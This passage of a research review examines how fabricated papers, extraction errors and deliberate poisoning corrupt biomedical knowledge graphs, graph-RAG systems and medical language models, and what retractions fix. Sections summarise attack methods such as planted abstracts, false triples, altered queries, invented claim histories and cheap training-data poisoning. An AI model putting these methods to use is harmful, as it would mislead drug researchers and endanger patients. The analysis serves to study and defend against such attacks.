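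Yang and colleagues then compared a graph built from a year of preprints on bioRxiv, a server for biology papers, with a Medline graph cut down to the same number of nodes. The preprint graph was more vulnerable to attacks on single diseases at every filter setting they tried. They attribute this to the higher quality of reviewed papers, but a difference in the number of links is at least as likely an explanation. They matched only the number of nodes, and a year of preprints probably produces fewer links per node than decades of Medline papers. The comparison also can't show whether peer review would stop a fake paper, because the researchers added the fake abstract to both collections without review.

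Yang and colleagues tested the default filter, which removes extracted links that look untrustworthy, at three levels of strictness. Drug rankings rose substantially at the low and medium levels, and much less at the high level. But the high level also removed many genuine links, which made the graph's ordinary predictions worse. The p-values for the lower two levels are very small (below 10⁻³¹ at the medium level), but they show only that the rise isn't due to chance, not how large it was.

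Scorpius selects claims partly for their plausibility, so the links it adds are among the hardest for a plausibility filter to catch. Yang and colleagues also describe a version in which the attacker knows the filter and avoids any link it would reject.

A second filter used GPT-4 to judge the text of the papers, and 78.2% of the malicious papers passed at its strict setting. Newer language models may well do better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but attackers can use them too. Even a better model may miss a fake abstract if it reads only the text, since the abstract can be fluent, consistent and scientifically reasonable but describe an experiment that nobody ran. Human evaluators also found it hard to tell Scorpius's abstracts from human-written ones.

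The researchers did all of this on their own computers. They didn't post anything to a preprint server, so no moderator could reject it and no curator had to decide whether to include it. They wrote only abstracts, without the data, methods and references that could expose a fake paper. They also ignored publication dates, although they suspect that fast-moving topics such as COVID-19 are easier to poison.

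Yang and colleagues measured how drugs ranked, but not whether the rankings changed scientists' decisions. A scientist who finds an unfamiliar drug in the top ten may look up the paper behind it and dismiss the drug, especially if it has no sensible connection with the disease. Many of the drug-disease pairs in the experiment probably had none, since the researchers drew the diseases at random, whereas an attacker would choose a pair that experts might believe.

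### Poisoned facts and altered queries

Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, attacked systems that answer questions involving more than one link, as doctors' questions often do. For example, "What treats the illness behind this sore throat?" requires a step from symptom to disease and another from disease to treatment. These systems turn the question into an embedding one step at a time. They start from the symptom, estimate where the embeddings of the diseases that cause it should lie, combine that estimate with those for any other symptoms in the question, and then estimate where the treatments should lie. They return the nodes whose embeddings are closest to this final estimate.

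The medical graph in the experiment came from a public graph for drug repurposing. It had about 85,000 nodes and 5.6 million triples, including material from GNBR and Hetionet. Xi and colleagues' attack, ROAR, has a trigger and a chosen answer. In the treatment test, the trigger was a sore throat and the chosen answer was throat lozenges, which the unpoisoned system ranked low. The attacker wanted lozenges in the top five for every treatment question that involved a sore throat. In a second version, the attacker only wanted to push the correct answers out of the top five.

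Xi and colleagues gave the attacker half of the graph's triples and the general type of embedding model, but not the trained model or the questions used to train it. The attacker trains a substitute model on the known half, works out how the embeddings around the trigger would have to change, and looks for false facts that would change them in roughly that way. Each false fact has to be of a plausible type, so the attacker can't add one in which a symptom treats a disease.

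The attacker could also use evasion, altering the question by adding a piece of evidence that leads towards the chosen answer. The table gives the share of questions for which the answer in the left-hand column appeared in the top five.

| Answer | No attack | False facts | Altered questions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's chosen treatment | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Attacker's chosen diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
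| Correct treatment | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Correct diagnosis | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The 0.97 result gets the most attention in the paper, but the 0.86 result matters more for medicine. Xi and colleagues took the idea of altered questions from computer security, where a virus writer can make the virus behave in misleading ways and so influence what an analyst searches for. Altering a doctor's questions this way would require putting a false finding into each patient's record, whereas false facts in a shared graph affect everyone who queries it.

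Treatments were easier to promote than diagnoses, but correct treatments were harder to hide than correct diagnoses. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the graph's structure, in which a treatment is connected to 16.2 diagnoses on average. Those connections probably provide many routes to a treatment, which would make it easier to promote and harder to hide.

The attack can also work when the target answer is much less plausible than lozenges for a sore throat. On Freebase, a general collection of facts, Xi and colleagues tried to make a system name *The Communist Manifesto* in answer to questions about editions of "Doctor of Medicine". It never appeared in the top five answers before the attack. With false facts alone, it appeared there for 62% of the questions.

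The attacks need more than one link. The combined attack performed nearly its best with 50 to 100 false facts and one or two pieces of added evidence. It did worse with 200 facts, apparently because the facts began to interfere with each other. Fifty facts are less than a thousandth of one percent of the medical graph, but Xi and colleagues inserted them directly. An attacker who had to publish them would need dozens of claims about sore throats to be extracted into the graph, and that many related claims may be easier to notice than Scorpius's single abstract.

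Attacks worked better when the attacker knew more about the system. False facts raised the share of questions for which the model returned the attacker's chosen treatment by 0.76 when the attacker's stand-in was the same type as the real model, and by 0.50 when it was a different type. Attacks also became much weaker once the attacker knew less than about a third of the medical graph, but this doesn't protect graphs that are free to download. In tests on a computer-security graph, questions with more conditions were harder to corrupt. The same may be true of questions about a patient with several recorded symptoms, since each symptom limits the possible answers.

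For treatment questions that didn't involve the trigger, a sore throat, the false facts lowered the share with a correct answer in the top five by only 0.01. A maintainer who reran the usual accuracy test after an update would have no reason to suspect anything.

Xi and colleagues tried to clean the graph by deleting the facts that fitted worst with their surroundings. Deleting the worst 10% lowered the system's score on ordinary diagnosis questions from 0.87 to 0.84, and deleting 30% lowered it to 0.67. They also trained a system on altered questions to make it resist them, but this did not protect it against false facts in the graph.

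### Graphs that language models consult

Language models increasingly use knowledge graphs too. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds triples that seem relevant to a question and copies them into the model's prompt. Developers use RAG to keep answers factual and up to date. However, a false triple can affect an answer as soon as the search program retrieves it, without any retraining.

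Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, measured how much this can harm four such systems. They used general-knowledge questions from Freebase, not medical ones. One question asks in which country the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot, and a single false link between Manchester and England is enough to make a system answer "the United Kingdom".

In the experiment, the attacker could see the graph and add to it, but could not delete anything. The attacker didn't know the language model, the search program or the correct answers. For each question, GPT-4 suggested five plausible-sounding wrong answers, and the attack added up to four triples to support each one. The attack therefore added at most 20 triples per question, less than 0.5% of the roughly 4,200 that surrounded a typical question. All of the added triples used nodes and relations already in the graph.

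The table shows results on 1,628 questions. The first three columns of figures give the share of questions for which the system returned exactly the correct set of answers. The last column gives the share for which a planted answer ranked first after the attack.

| System | No attack | 20 random triples | 20 chosen triples | Planted answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 45.8% | 40.9% | 8.9% | 42.8% |
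| SubgraphRAG | 51.3% | 49.7% | 27.5% | 18.9% |
| GCR | 44.3% | 44.0% | 34.5% | 14.4% |
| G-retriever | 31.9% | 31.6% | 25.9% | 15.0% |

RoG's exact-match score fell from 45.8% to 8.9%, but exact match is a harsh test. RoG still gave at least one correct answer to 75.6% of the questions, compared with 85.9% before the attack. The share of its answers that were right fell much further, from 74.0% to 34.2%. So in most cases the attack added wrong answers next to the right ones. On a question about which drugs treat a disease, that would be like adding a false drug to an otherwise correct list, and a reader who recognised the other names might be more inclined to trust it.

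The search program retrieved at least one planted triple for over 90% of the attacked questions, but the language models often left it out of their answers. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to knowledge the models already had from training. GCR probably benefited from that knowledge because a general-purpose model, GPT-3.5-turbo, makes the final choice among answers proposed by a model specialised in the graph. RoG relies on a specialised model for the answer itself. Zhao and colleagues also found that models that reasoned better with graphs were more sensitive to poisoned graphs.

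A language model's prior knowledge protects it well against false triples in questions about films and countries. It is likely to offer less protection in questions about a disease with a few hundred known patients or a drug approved last month, because the model's training data may contain little that contradicts a false triple. Doctors would also most want the graph's help with those questions. The table is therefore not a reliable forecast for medicine, and the language models in it are several generations old.

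GraphRAG systems build a graph from a collection of documents. An attacker could plant a text in the collection and let the system extract the triples, much as Scorpius does. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) reports that the graph makes earlier text-poisoning attacks less effective but also lets an attacker target several questions with one text.

*KEPo* (2026) offers an explanation for the first of these findings. Planted text tends to produce a small cluster of nodes with few links to the rest of the graph, so the search program ranks it low and it seldom reaches the model. The attack in *KEPo* therefore connects the false claim to genuine nodes through an invented history in which accepted knowledge develops into that claim. The paper reports better results than earlier attacks, both on graph-based systems and on those that search plain text. An invented history could be particularly hard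 to recognise in medicine, where new trials do overturn old advice.

### A graph as fact-checker

Researchers have also used a biomedical knowledge graph as a defence. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues poisoned the training text of language models, then used a knowledge graph to check what the models wrote. Models produced more harmful statements when as little as 0.001% of their training text was replaced with medical misinformation. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the damage, according to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system whose researchers led the work. Generating 50,000 fake articles cost the team less than $100.

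Their check uses GPT-4 to break a model's answer into triples, then looks up each one in the graph. An embedding model matches terms that are worded differently, such as "lung cancer" and "lung carcinoma". The check flags a claim as potentially harmful if the graph doesn't contain its triple. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful passages with a precision of 80.3%, so about one in five flagged passages was harmless.

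This check treats every claim in the graph as true and every claim missing from it as false. Treating missing claims as false explains many of the false alarms. Alber and colleagues also tried the check with the Unified Medical Language System, a large public resource that mostly records which medical terms mean the same thing. It has so few other relations that no path leads from appendicitis to appendectomy. With this resource, the check recognised only about 11% of the true, harmless claims. It caught 94.5% of the harmful passages, but any check that rejects nearly every claim would catch most of them.

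Their preferred graph, BIOS, is much better but still incomplete. When Alber and colleagues replaced GPT-4's extraction with manual extraction, precision rose only from 80.3% to 80.9%. When they tested the check on triples from the graph itself and scrambled versions of them, it made almost no mistakes. Most of the false alarms on real text therefore seem to come from claims that BIOS lacks or that the check can't match to it. Claims about a new treatment would cause false alarms until somebody updated the graph.

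The check assumes that everything in the graph is true, which is more dangerous if somebody is trying to poison the graph. Software extracted BIOS from papers and abstracts in PubMed, a database that includes Medline, and the result isn't hand-checked. Alber and colleagues then cut it down to 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triples. The graph that Scorpius poisoned was also extracted by software from much the same literature. If a fake abstract got a false triple into BIOS, the check would approve the false claim whenever a language model made it.

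One false triple would be enough to mislead a lookup, even for a well-known drug. A lookup depends only on whether that triple is in the graph, so the drug's genuine links can't weaken the attack as they can in an embedding model.

The check's handling of negative statements would make matters worse. Graphs such as BIOS record what a drug treats but hardly ever what it doesn't. To judge the statement that aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke (a bleed in the brain, which aspirin can aggravate), the check looks for the opposite triple, that aspirin may treat it. The graph has no such triple, so the check correctly accepts the statement. If an attacker added that triple, the check would approve a recommendation of aspirin and flag the warning against it as misinformation. Alber and colleagues didn't test this case, but it follows from the procedure they describe.

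A rule against contradictions might catch some of these errors, since a drug shouldn't both treat a condition and be unsafe for people who have it. Alber and colleagues wrote such rules for BIOS but left them out of the final version. The rules barely changed the results, and writing them by hand would be impractical for a graph with many more relations.

The check can still help against the attack that mainly worried Alber and colleagues, which was misinformation on open web pages. Anyone can publish such pages, and language models train on them in bulk. Alber and colleagues classed PubMed as a stable source because the US National Library of Medicine oversees it, but they conceded that even well-run collections can let false material through. A graph extracted from PubMed offers independent evidence against a false claim on a website, but not against one in a PubMed paper, because the same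 paper could mislead the language model and put the matching triple into the graph.

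## How much false material reaches real biomedical graphs, and who relies on them?

The attacks in the previous section all took place on researchers' own computers. Graphs in everyday use also receive false claims, but the well-documented ones come from companies that sell fabricated papers, scientists who make honest mistakes, and extraction software that misreads genuine text, rather than from attempts to manipulate a graph.

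A deliberate attack would be hard to tell apart from this background. Suppose the maker of an obscure drug buys two fabricated papers that connect the drug with a disease. The next update of a graph turns them into links, and the drug rises in the rankings. If a journal later retracted the papers, its notice would describe their faults, not the reason somebody wanted them. Zhu, Jia and Leung (2024), in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, collected journals' reasons for retracting 887 papers on microRNAs, short molecules that regulate genes. The ten most common reasons include fabrication for sale, duplicated images and unreliable results. None of the ten concerns a paper's purpose, so the drug maker's papers would look like any other fabricated papers.

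The graph's maintainers would probably miss the attack as well. Xi and colleagues' experiment suggests that a routine accuracy test might not expose it. Someone would have to compare the drug's rank before and after the update, then trace the change to a paper. Vittor and colleagues point out that even widely used graphs are often released as single snapshots. In those cases, there is no earlier version to compare. A lack of confirmed cases would therefore be weak evidence that nobody has tried such an attack.

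### Papers made for sale

Paper mills are companies that fabricate papers and sell them to researchers who need publications. At the end of October 2026, the database of Retraction Watch, a group that records retractions, contained 62,735 retracted papers, according to *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026). The database lists a paper mill among the reasons for retracting 11,716 of them, almost a fifth.

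Journals can retract only the fakes that somebody has found. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) estimated how many remain in cancer research by training BERT, a small language model, to recognize paper-mill papers from their titles and abstracts. Mills often work from templates, changing little except the names of genes, drugs or diseases, and the researchers expected the templates to leave traces in the wording. They trained the model on most of a set of 2,202 retracted paper-mill papers and 2,202 presumably genuine ones. It then flagged 261,245 of 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, or 9.87%.

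That figure includes false alarms and leaves out fakes that the model missed. On papers held back from training, the model caught 87% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 4% of the genuine papers. On a second set, which specialists in manipulated images had compiled, it again caught 87% but wrongly flagged only 1%. If p is the true share of fakes and a is the false-alarm rate, the model should flag a share of

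0.87 × p + a × (1 − p)

Setting this equal to 0.0987 gives a true share of about 7% if the false-alarm rate is 4%, and about 10% if it is 1%. The lower rate fits the older papers better, because the model flagged only around 1% of papers from the early 2000s, which would be very unlikely if it wrongly flagged 4% of all genuine papers. Scancar and colleagues more cautiously use the higher false-alarm rate and assume a true share of 10%, which means that around 30% of the flagged papers are genuine.

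Both false-alarm rates may be underestimates, because the genuine papers in the tests weren't typical. Most came from Nordic institutions, Taiwan's most cited research or four leading journals, including *Cell*. An honest paper from an ordinary hospital may resemble a template more than a paper in *Cell* does. The problem is most serious for China. The model flagged 36% of cancer papers from there, but only 101 of the 2,202 presumably genuine papers came from Chinese institutions.

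Two results support the model. Chinese papers made up 90% of the fakes it missed, which would be surprising if it were only detecting the way Chinese authors write English. It also flagged 72% of 873 papers in which other researchers had found wrong cell lines or genetic sequences, although its input contained no information about those errors.

If even 7% of the collection were fake, that would be about 190,000 papers. In June 2025, Retraction Watch listed 2,270 retracted paper-mill papers from the same collection, roughly one for every 80 fakes. Deleting every retracted paper from a graph would therefore leave almost all the fakes in it.

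Fakes also cluster in the fields that supply many of the links in these graphs. The model flagged 22% of papers on stomach cancer and 20% of those on liver cancer. It flagged more than 10% in cancer biology, in treatment and in diagnosis, but under 2% in epidemiology. Many known fakes are about microRNAs and other molecules that regulate genes, so they probably produce more false links between genes and cancers than between drugs and cancers. These errors can still affect a drug's rank, because models such as TxGNN use gene links to connect drugs with diseases. Restricting a graph to prestigious journals wouldn't keep the fakes out, since the model flagged over 10% of 2022 cancer papers in the top tenth of journals by impact factor.

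The annual number of flagged papers stopped growing after 2022. Publishers may have become better at rejecting fakes, and PubMed may not yet have listed every recent paper. Scancar and colleagues also suggest that paper mills may have changed their templates after ChatGPT was released. The classifier learned mainly from papers published between 2013 and 2023, so it could miss many fakes that a newer language model wrote from scratch.

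### From a false paper to a false link

To study a gene, laboratories often use a short genetic sequence that should match it. *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences* found 712 papers that wrongly identified such sequences. A paper with this error may report what happens when researchers switch off gene A, although their material targets gene B or no gene at all. The error occurs in both honest and fabricated papers, though a fabricated paper can also make a claim that happens to be true.

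Five gene databases that rely on text mining each contained between 1 and 207 of the 712 papers, with the most in databases of microRNA functions. Journals had retracted only 11 of the papers, and eight of the retraction notices didn't mention the wrong sequences.

Extraction software also adds errors. Many biomedical graphs use SemRep, a program from the US National Library of Medicine that extracts claims from sentences using grammatical and medical rules. *A framework for disease-specific information extraction from biomedical literature and open databases*, by Svolou, Aisopos and colleagues, cites estimates of 75% to 96% for its precision, depending on the type of relation, and 55% to 70% for its recall. By these estimates, 4 to 25 of every 100 claims SemRep extracts are wrong, and it misses 30 to 45 of every 100 it should find.

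SemMedDB, the National Library of Medicine's database of SemRep's output, contains 130,480,195 claims from 37,233,341 publication records, according to the library's *SemMedDB download* page. At SemRep's estimated precision, between 5 million and 33 million of those claims would be extraction errors. The database averages 3.5 claims per record, so 190,000 fabricated cancer papers would supply about 670,000 claims. These figures are rough because many claims repeat one another and the precision estimates cover only some types of relation. Still, extraction errors probably outnumber claims from fabricated cancer papers several times over.

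Misreadings may do less harm per claim, however, because they are scattered over the whole graph, and scattered errors tend to have little effect. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, random triples did far less damage than chosen ones. Fakes from paper mills probably fall between the two. Nobody has optimised them to mislead a model, but they concentrate on a few cancers and a few kinds of molecule, where one fake can support another.

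In some graphs, a paper can have an effect even if the software extracts no claim from it. Svolou and colleagues built a graph for nine rare neurological, metabolic and muscular disorders from 34,712 articles. Each article is a node linked to the concepts it mentions and to its subject headings. An article on Leigh disease that mentions a drug therefore connects the drug to the disease in two steps, even if it describes the drug as useless. The model predicts treatments from paths of up to three links, and the researchers found that including which concepts occur together in an article seemed to improve its predictions. A fake paper might therefore be able to promote a drug in such a graph just by mentioning it.

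### One claim's route into a working graph

Every Cure, a non-profit that looks for new uses for existing drugs, combines many graphs and databases. According to its *Association Summary*, SemMedDB is the largest source, with 20.2 million links. STRING, a database of protein interactions, supplies 10.9 million, and PrimeKG 9.0 million.

Suppose a paper published in January 2023 falsely claims that a drug treats stomach cancer. PubMed lists the paper, SemRep extracts the claim from its abstract, and SemMedDB stores it. The claim then enters RTX-KG2, a graph that merges SemMedDB with DrugBank, Reactome and other sources. Every Cure uses RTX-KG2 in turn, and its *First-level Knowledge Sources* gives the graph's strong coverage of drugs, their targets and diseases as a reason for including it. None of these steps requires anyone to repeat the experiment or even read the paper.

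If a journal retracted the paper after 22 months, the median time from publication to retraction for the microRNA papers that Zhu and colleagues studied, the retraction would come in November 2024. But the National Library of Medicine has stopped updating SemMedDB, and the final version covers the literature only up to 8 May 2024. The claim would stay in SemMedDB, so the people who maintain the later graphs would have to make any correction.

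The Translator, a US government project that joins biomedical databases into one searchable system, also takes SemMedDB's links from RTX-KG2. NCATS Translator's *SemMedDB Minimal Reference Ingest Guide (RIG)* lists the links that its builders discard:

- those with a type of relation that the project doesn't use
- those without a supporting publication
- some that connect a node to itself
- those that join the wrong kinds of thing, such as a disease that treats a drug

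None of these filters would remove the claim about stomach cancer, because a retracted paper still counts as a supporting publication. But the builders keep the list of publications behind each link, so someone could check those publications against Retraction Watch's records.

The guide also lists the relation between drugs and diseases as "treats or applied or studied to treat". That would cover a drug that researchers tested against a disease without success. Such a link is accurate, but a model that uses it as evidence of benefit will wrongly infer that the drug works.

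Because SemMedDB is no longer updated, a paper published today can't reach Every Cure through it. An attacker would need a graph that still extracts claims from new papers, or a curated database that accepts the paper. However, false claims from before May 2024 remain in circulation.

Every Cure also counts the links in its graph that lack two basic labels about their origin, one for the kind of evidence and the other for whether a person or a program produced the claim. The August 2025 version had 3.38 million such links out of 68.27 million (5.0%), and a later version had 3.54 million out of 81.15 million (4.4%). A link with both labels can still be false, but the labels let a user separate what software extracted from what a curator entered.

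The effect of a false claim also depends on the graph's structure. Every Cure's *KG Dashboard* (2025) reports that in the August 2025 version, the median disease on Every Cure's list had 49 neighbours and the median drug had 930. If diseases with few links are as easy to influence in this graph as they were in the simulations, a false claim linking a drug to a disease would affect the disease more than the drug.

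### What a retraction changes

Curators can correct a database when papers it cites are retracted, as they did at Reactome, a database of molecular reactions. Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026*, describe programs that check every paper Reactome cites against PubMed's retraction labels and Retraction Watch. They found 62 retracted papers among 39,806 references and judged 51 of the 62 unusable. Curators then reviewed 90 reactions that the papers might have affected, leaving 6 unchanged, revising 66 and removing 18. They also revised 108 written descriptions.

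Retractions usually led to corrections but seldom to deletions. The 18 deleted reactions were about 0.1% of Reactome's total. Ragueneau and colleagues credit two long-standing rules. Curators select a few authoritative papers instead of covering the whole literature, and they rely on at least two independent expert sources where possible. The check counts only retracted papers, so it doesn't measure how many undiscovered fakes Reactome contains. But the rules should help against those too, since curators apply them before any retraction.

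Wikidata, a general knowledge graph that volunteers maintain, has a similar problem on a small scale. Willighagen (2025), in *Retracted articles in Wikidata*, counted 499 statements that cite a retracted article as support. Some may also have valid sources, and he objects only to claims that rest on a retracted article alone. Willighagen, who also helps curate WikiPathways, a database of biological processes, recalls that he and a colleague once wanted access to Retraction Watch's database of retractions but couldn't afford it. Crossref, an organisation that registers publications, has since bought that database and made it free, so cost no longer prevents curators from checking it.

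PubMed's own retraction labels are incomplete. *The landscape of biomedical research* reports that PubMed classified 13,569 papers as retracted in April 2023. That September, Retraction Watch listed 18,786 retracted papers that were also in PubMed. New retractions during those five months explain part of the gap, but a graph builder who relied only on PubMed's labels could still have missed thousands of retracted papers.

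Many graphs take claims from the Gene Ontology, a shared system for describing what genes do. *The Confidence Information Ontology*, from 2015, points out that when Gene Ontology curators removed a claim after a retraction, they kept no record of it. Another curator who later came across the paper might assume that nobody had processed it and enter the same claim again. A graph builder with an old copy of the data would find no record of why the claim had been removed.

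Biomedical graphs often contain old copies of their source data. PrimeKG, the graph behind TxGNN, dates from 2023, so a correction that Reactome makes today doesn't change it. OptimusKG records the version of each source, and Vittor and colleagues designed its software so that others can rebuild the graph from the original data. A rebuild with newer versions would include the source databases' corrections, but someone would have to do it and then retrain any model that learned from the old graph.

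Retracted claims can also re-enter a graph through papers that repeat them. Zhu and colleagues examined 478 citations that a sample of microRNA papers had received after retraction, and only 19 of the citing articles, about 4%, acknowledged the retraction. Most of the citations appeared in introductions, discussions and the main text of reviews, so software that reads only abstracts would miss many of them. Svolou and colleagues' software reads full articles where it can, so it could extract a retracted claim from an honest paper that repeats it. Deleting the links that came from the retracted paper would not remove this copy.

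### Who uses the rankings, and who checks them

Every Cure lists about 1,800 drugs and 22,000 diseases, according to its *Public Data Releases*. That makes nearly 40 million possible pairs, far more than people can study, so they have to rely on a ranking to choose which ones to examine. Every Cure publishes the graph along with the lists, which helps outside researchers find errors but would also help an attacker test an attack in advance.

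The easiest way for a drug-repurposing team to check a highly ranked drug is to read the papers about it, but this is weak protection against a fabricated paper. The team may find the same paper that put the link in the graph and take it as confirmation. If that paper has been retracted, their copy may not be marked. A study cited in *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* found that only 39% of retracted papers in emergency medicine carried a watermark. If the graph records the source of each link, the team can see when the whole case for a drug depends on one paper, which gives them more reason to be suspicious.

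A new laboratory experiment or clinical trial provides evidence that doesn't depend on the graph. But a repurposed drug is already on the market, and in many countries a doctor may prescribe it for another disease without waiting for a trial. Huang and colleagues compared TxGNN's rankings with prescriptions at Mount Sinai, but this check is not fully independent. If a false claim had influenced both the prescriptions and the rankings, their agreement would have looked like a success.

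The diseases that SHEPHERD suggests are genetic, so a doctor can often test a suggestion against the patient's DNA. That is a much stronger check than reading another paper, but it still depends partly on published claims, because a laboratory that finds an unusual variant in a gene uses them to help decide whether the variant causes the disease.

Earlier-stage projects have more checks ahead. Svolou and colleagues, for example, rank drugs as candidates for further investigation and call their results preliminary. Their work is part of SIMPATHIC, a research project whose medical experts chose which kinds of prediction to study.

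Pharmaceutical companies use biomedical graphs too. AstraZeneca built BIKG, which Vittor and colleagues list among the graphs designed for drug development. A company that plans to spend years on a drug has good reason to repeat the crucial experiments first, and regulators require trials before it can sell a new drug. A false link is therefore more likely to waste a laboratory's time than to reach a patient directly. Still, false material can reach the trials, since some of them cite papers from the 712 with wrong genetic sequences.

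## What does a false prediction cost in medicine?

The harm from a false prediction depends largely on when somebody catches it. A laboratory that tests a useless drug loses money and time. A clinical trial of the same drug also exposes patients to its side effects, and a doctor who prescribes it may delay a treatment that works. False negatives also do harm at every stage, but they are harder to notice because nobody keeps a record of untested drugs.

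The best-documented harm comes from false evidence that reached doctors through retracted clinical trials, a withdrawn preprint about ivermectin, and papers that linked harmless genetic variants to heart disease. None of these was an attack on a graph model, but they show what can happen when people rely on a false claim before anyone corrects it.

### In the laboratory

In an example with invented numbers, a laboratory tests the top ten drugs for each of 50 diseases, which makes 500 tests. If somebody has planted a useless drug in one of the lists, the laboratory wastes one test, or 0.2% of its budget.

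But the planted drug has also pushed another drug from tenth place to eleventh, so the laboratory never tests it. If that drug had a 5% chance of becoming a working treatment, and V is the value of such a treatment, the expected loss is

0.05 × V

If V is worth 1,000 tests, the loss is worth 50. The loss from displacing the drug exceeds the price of the test whenever V is worth more than 20 tests. A laboratory that valued a treatment at less than 20 tests would have had no reason to test the tenth drug.

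The laboratory runs 500 tests with or without the attack, so adding the wasted test to this loss would be double counting. The laboratory loses whatever the displaced drug's test might have found. If it recognised the planted drug and tested the drug in eleventh place as well, it would lose only the price of one extra test. However, a failed test would give it little reason for suspicion, since at least some of the genuine candidates in tenth place also fail.

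The loss may also be temporary. If another laboratory tests the displaced drug two years later, patients lose only two years of a possible treatment. But an attacker who planted one drug in each of the 50 lists would waste a tenth of the tests and, if every displaced drug had the same 5% chance, prevent or delay 2.5 treatments on average.

Laboratory tests also produce false positives. If one useless drug in 20 passes by chance, the planted drug has a 5% chance of going forward. The expected cost of the attack then includes 5% of the cost of the next stage, which may be a clinical trial.

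### In trials and guidelines

Doctors usually rely on guidelines rather than on a single trial. Guideline writers use systematic reviews, which often combine the results of several trials in a meta-analysis. A false trial can therefore affect treatment advice long after its publication.

In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) found 847 systematic reviews that had included data from at least one of 1,330 retracted trials. They then recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials. The effect changed direction in 8.4% of them, so a treatment that had looked better than the alternative now looked worse, or the reverse. Statistical significance changed in 16.0%, and the size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, summarises a smaller review in which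 significance changed in 18 of 173 meta-analyses, or about 10%.

Not all of these changes come from false data, because removing even an honest trial leaves fewer patients in the calculation and can change the result. Significance changed in 15.7% of the meta-analyses whose retracted trials had data problems, and in 16.0% of those whose trials were retracted for other reasons. The percentages therefore measure how much the conclusions depended on retracted trials, not how often those trials were wrong.

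Removing the retracted trials substantially changed the conclusions of 218 meta-analyses in 68 reviews, and 157 guideline documents used evidence from those reviews. One review, on drugs for nausea after surgery, combined eight trials comparing droperidol with a placebo and found almost no difference in how many patients became dizzy. Journals have since retracted all eight trials, which leaves no evidence on the question. A 2014 guideline that drew on the review called the safety of such drugs "well established".

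Retracted trials can also produce false negatives. A 2019 guideline on unexplained infertility advised doctors not to offer aromatase inhibitors, such as letrozole, on their own because they were no better than clomiphene. A review behind this advice had combined four trials that counted the egg follicles women developed, and found no clear difference between letrozole and clomiphene. One of the four has been retracted, and the other three show a small but clear difference, averaging 0.20 follicles. This may or may not matter to a couple, since a difference in follicles doesn't necessarily lead to a difference in births.

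Xu and colleagues did not count patients who received the wrong treatment. A guideline can also cite a distorted review without repeating the distorted result. For example, the same 2014 guideline did not use the review's comparison of droperidol with another drug. Removing 16 retracted trials from the 19 in that comparison reversed the direction of its result.

Journals also retract trials late. They took a median of 21.3 months after publication, and more than seven years for a quarter of the trials. Even then, many reviewers did not notice, and 38.3% of the reviews came out after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they included.

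### In treatment

Trials and doctors will probably catch a false prediction about a new drug before it does much harm. They are less likely to do so for an existing drug, because a doctor may prescribe it off-label, meaning for a use that the regulator has not approved. Ivermectin, which US regulators approved against certain parasites, is an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when many patients wanted a treatment before the trials had finished.

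One of the largest early trials of ivermectin for COVID-19, a preprint from Egypt, reported a fall in deaths of more than 90%, according to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*, and influenced all the meta-analyses in a prominent early review that favoured the drug. The preprint server withdrew it on 14 July 2021 because of plagiarism and data anomalies. In *Correction*, Cruciani admits that in August his team, unaware of the withdrawal, submitted a meta-analysis that included the trial.

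*Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022) compares this trial with more reliable ones. The suspect trial had a risk ratio of 0.08, meaning that patients on ivermectin died at 8% of the rate of the other patients. In trials with a low risk of bias, the ratio was 0.96, close to no effect, although the range of uncertainty (0.56 to 1.66) included both a real benefit and a real harm. The apparent benefit depended on other poor-quality studies as well as the suspect one. The paper was a correction. A journal editor recalls in a blog post at NEJM (2022) that the fake data came to light shortly after he published a favourable meta-analysis, and that its author promptly offered to retract it and analyse what had gone wrong.

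Later evidence did not support the drug. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ivermectin for treatment of COVID-19* concludes that ivermectin does not reduce the risk of death or of needing a ventilator. *Efficacy of Ivermectin, Chloroquine/Hydroxychloroquine, and Azithromycin in Managing COVID-19* reports that most studies found no significant benefit.

By then, many people had taken ivermectin. Before the pandemic, US pharmacies dispensed an average of 3,600 prescriptions for it a week, compared with more than 88,000 in the week ending 13 August 2021, according to *Rapid Increase in Ivermectin Prescriptions and Reports of Severe Illness* (2021), a health advisory from the CDC, the US public-health agency. Calls to poison centres about the drug had risen fivefold by July. One patient drank an injectable version made for cattle and spent nine days in hospital with confusion and hallucinations.

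The preprint explains only part of this, perhaps a small part. Prescriptions peaked a month after the preprint was withdrawn, and the CDC advisory doesn't mention it. In *Witness Testimony* to the US Congress, Aeschlimann (2021) describes social-media groups that promoted the drug. He also looked up a practitioner and a pharmacy that had made him suspicious. The practitioner's address was an office building with no obvious medical practice, and the pharmacy's was a warehouse. A doctor's judgement doesn't protect patients who can find a less careful prescriber or who buy the veterinary product.

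Trials did catch the bad lead, but they needed a great many patients and did not prevent its use. *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19* pooled twelve trials with 3,901 patients in total, and offers an explanation other than fraud for some of the favourable results. The risk ratio for death was 0.25 in regions where strongyloidiasis, a parasitic worm infection, is common. Elsewhere it was 0.84, which was not statistically significant. Ivermectin is an approved treatment for this infection, so it may have helped some COVID-19 patients by killing their worms.

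That matters for knowledge graphs because a plain triple such as (ivermectin, treats, COVID-19) cannot record the condition "in patients who also have worms". Software could therefore extract a misleading general claim from an honest trial.

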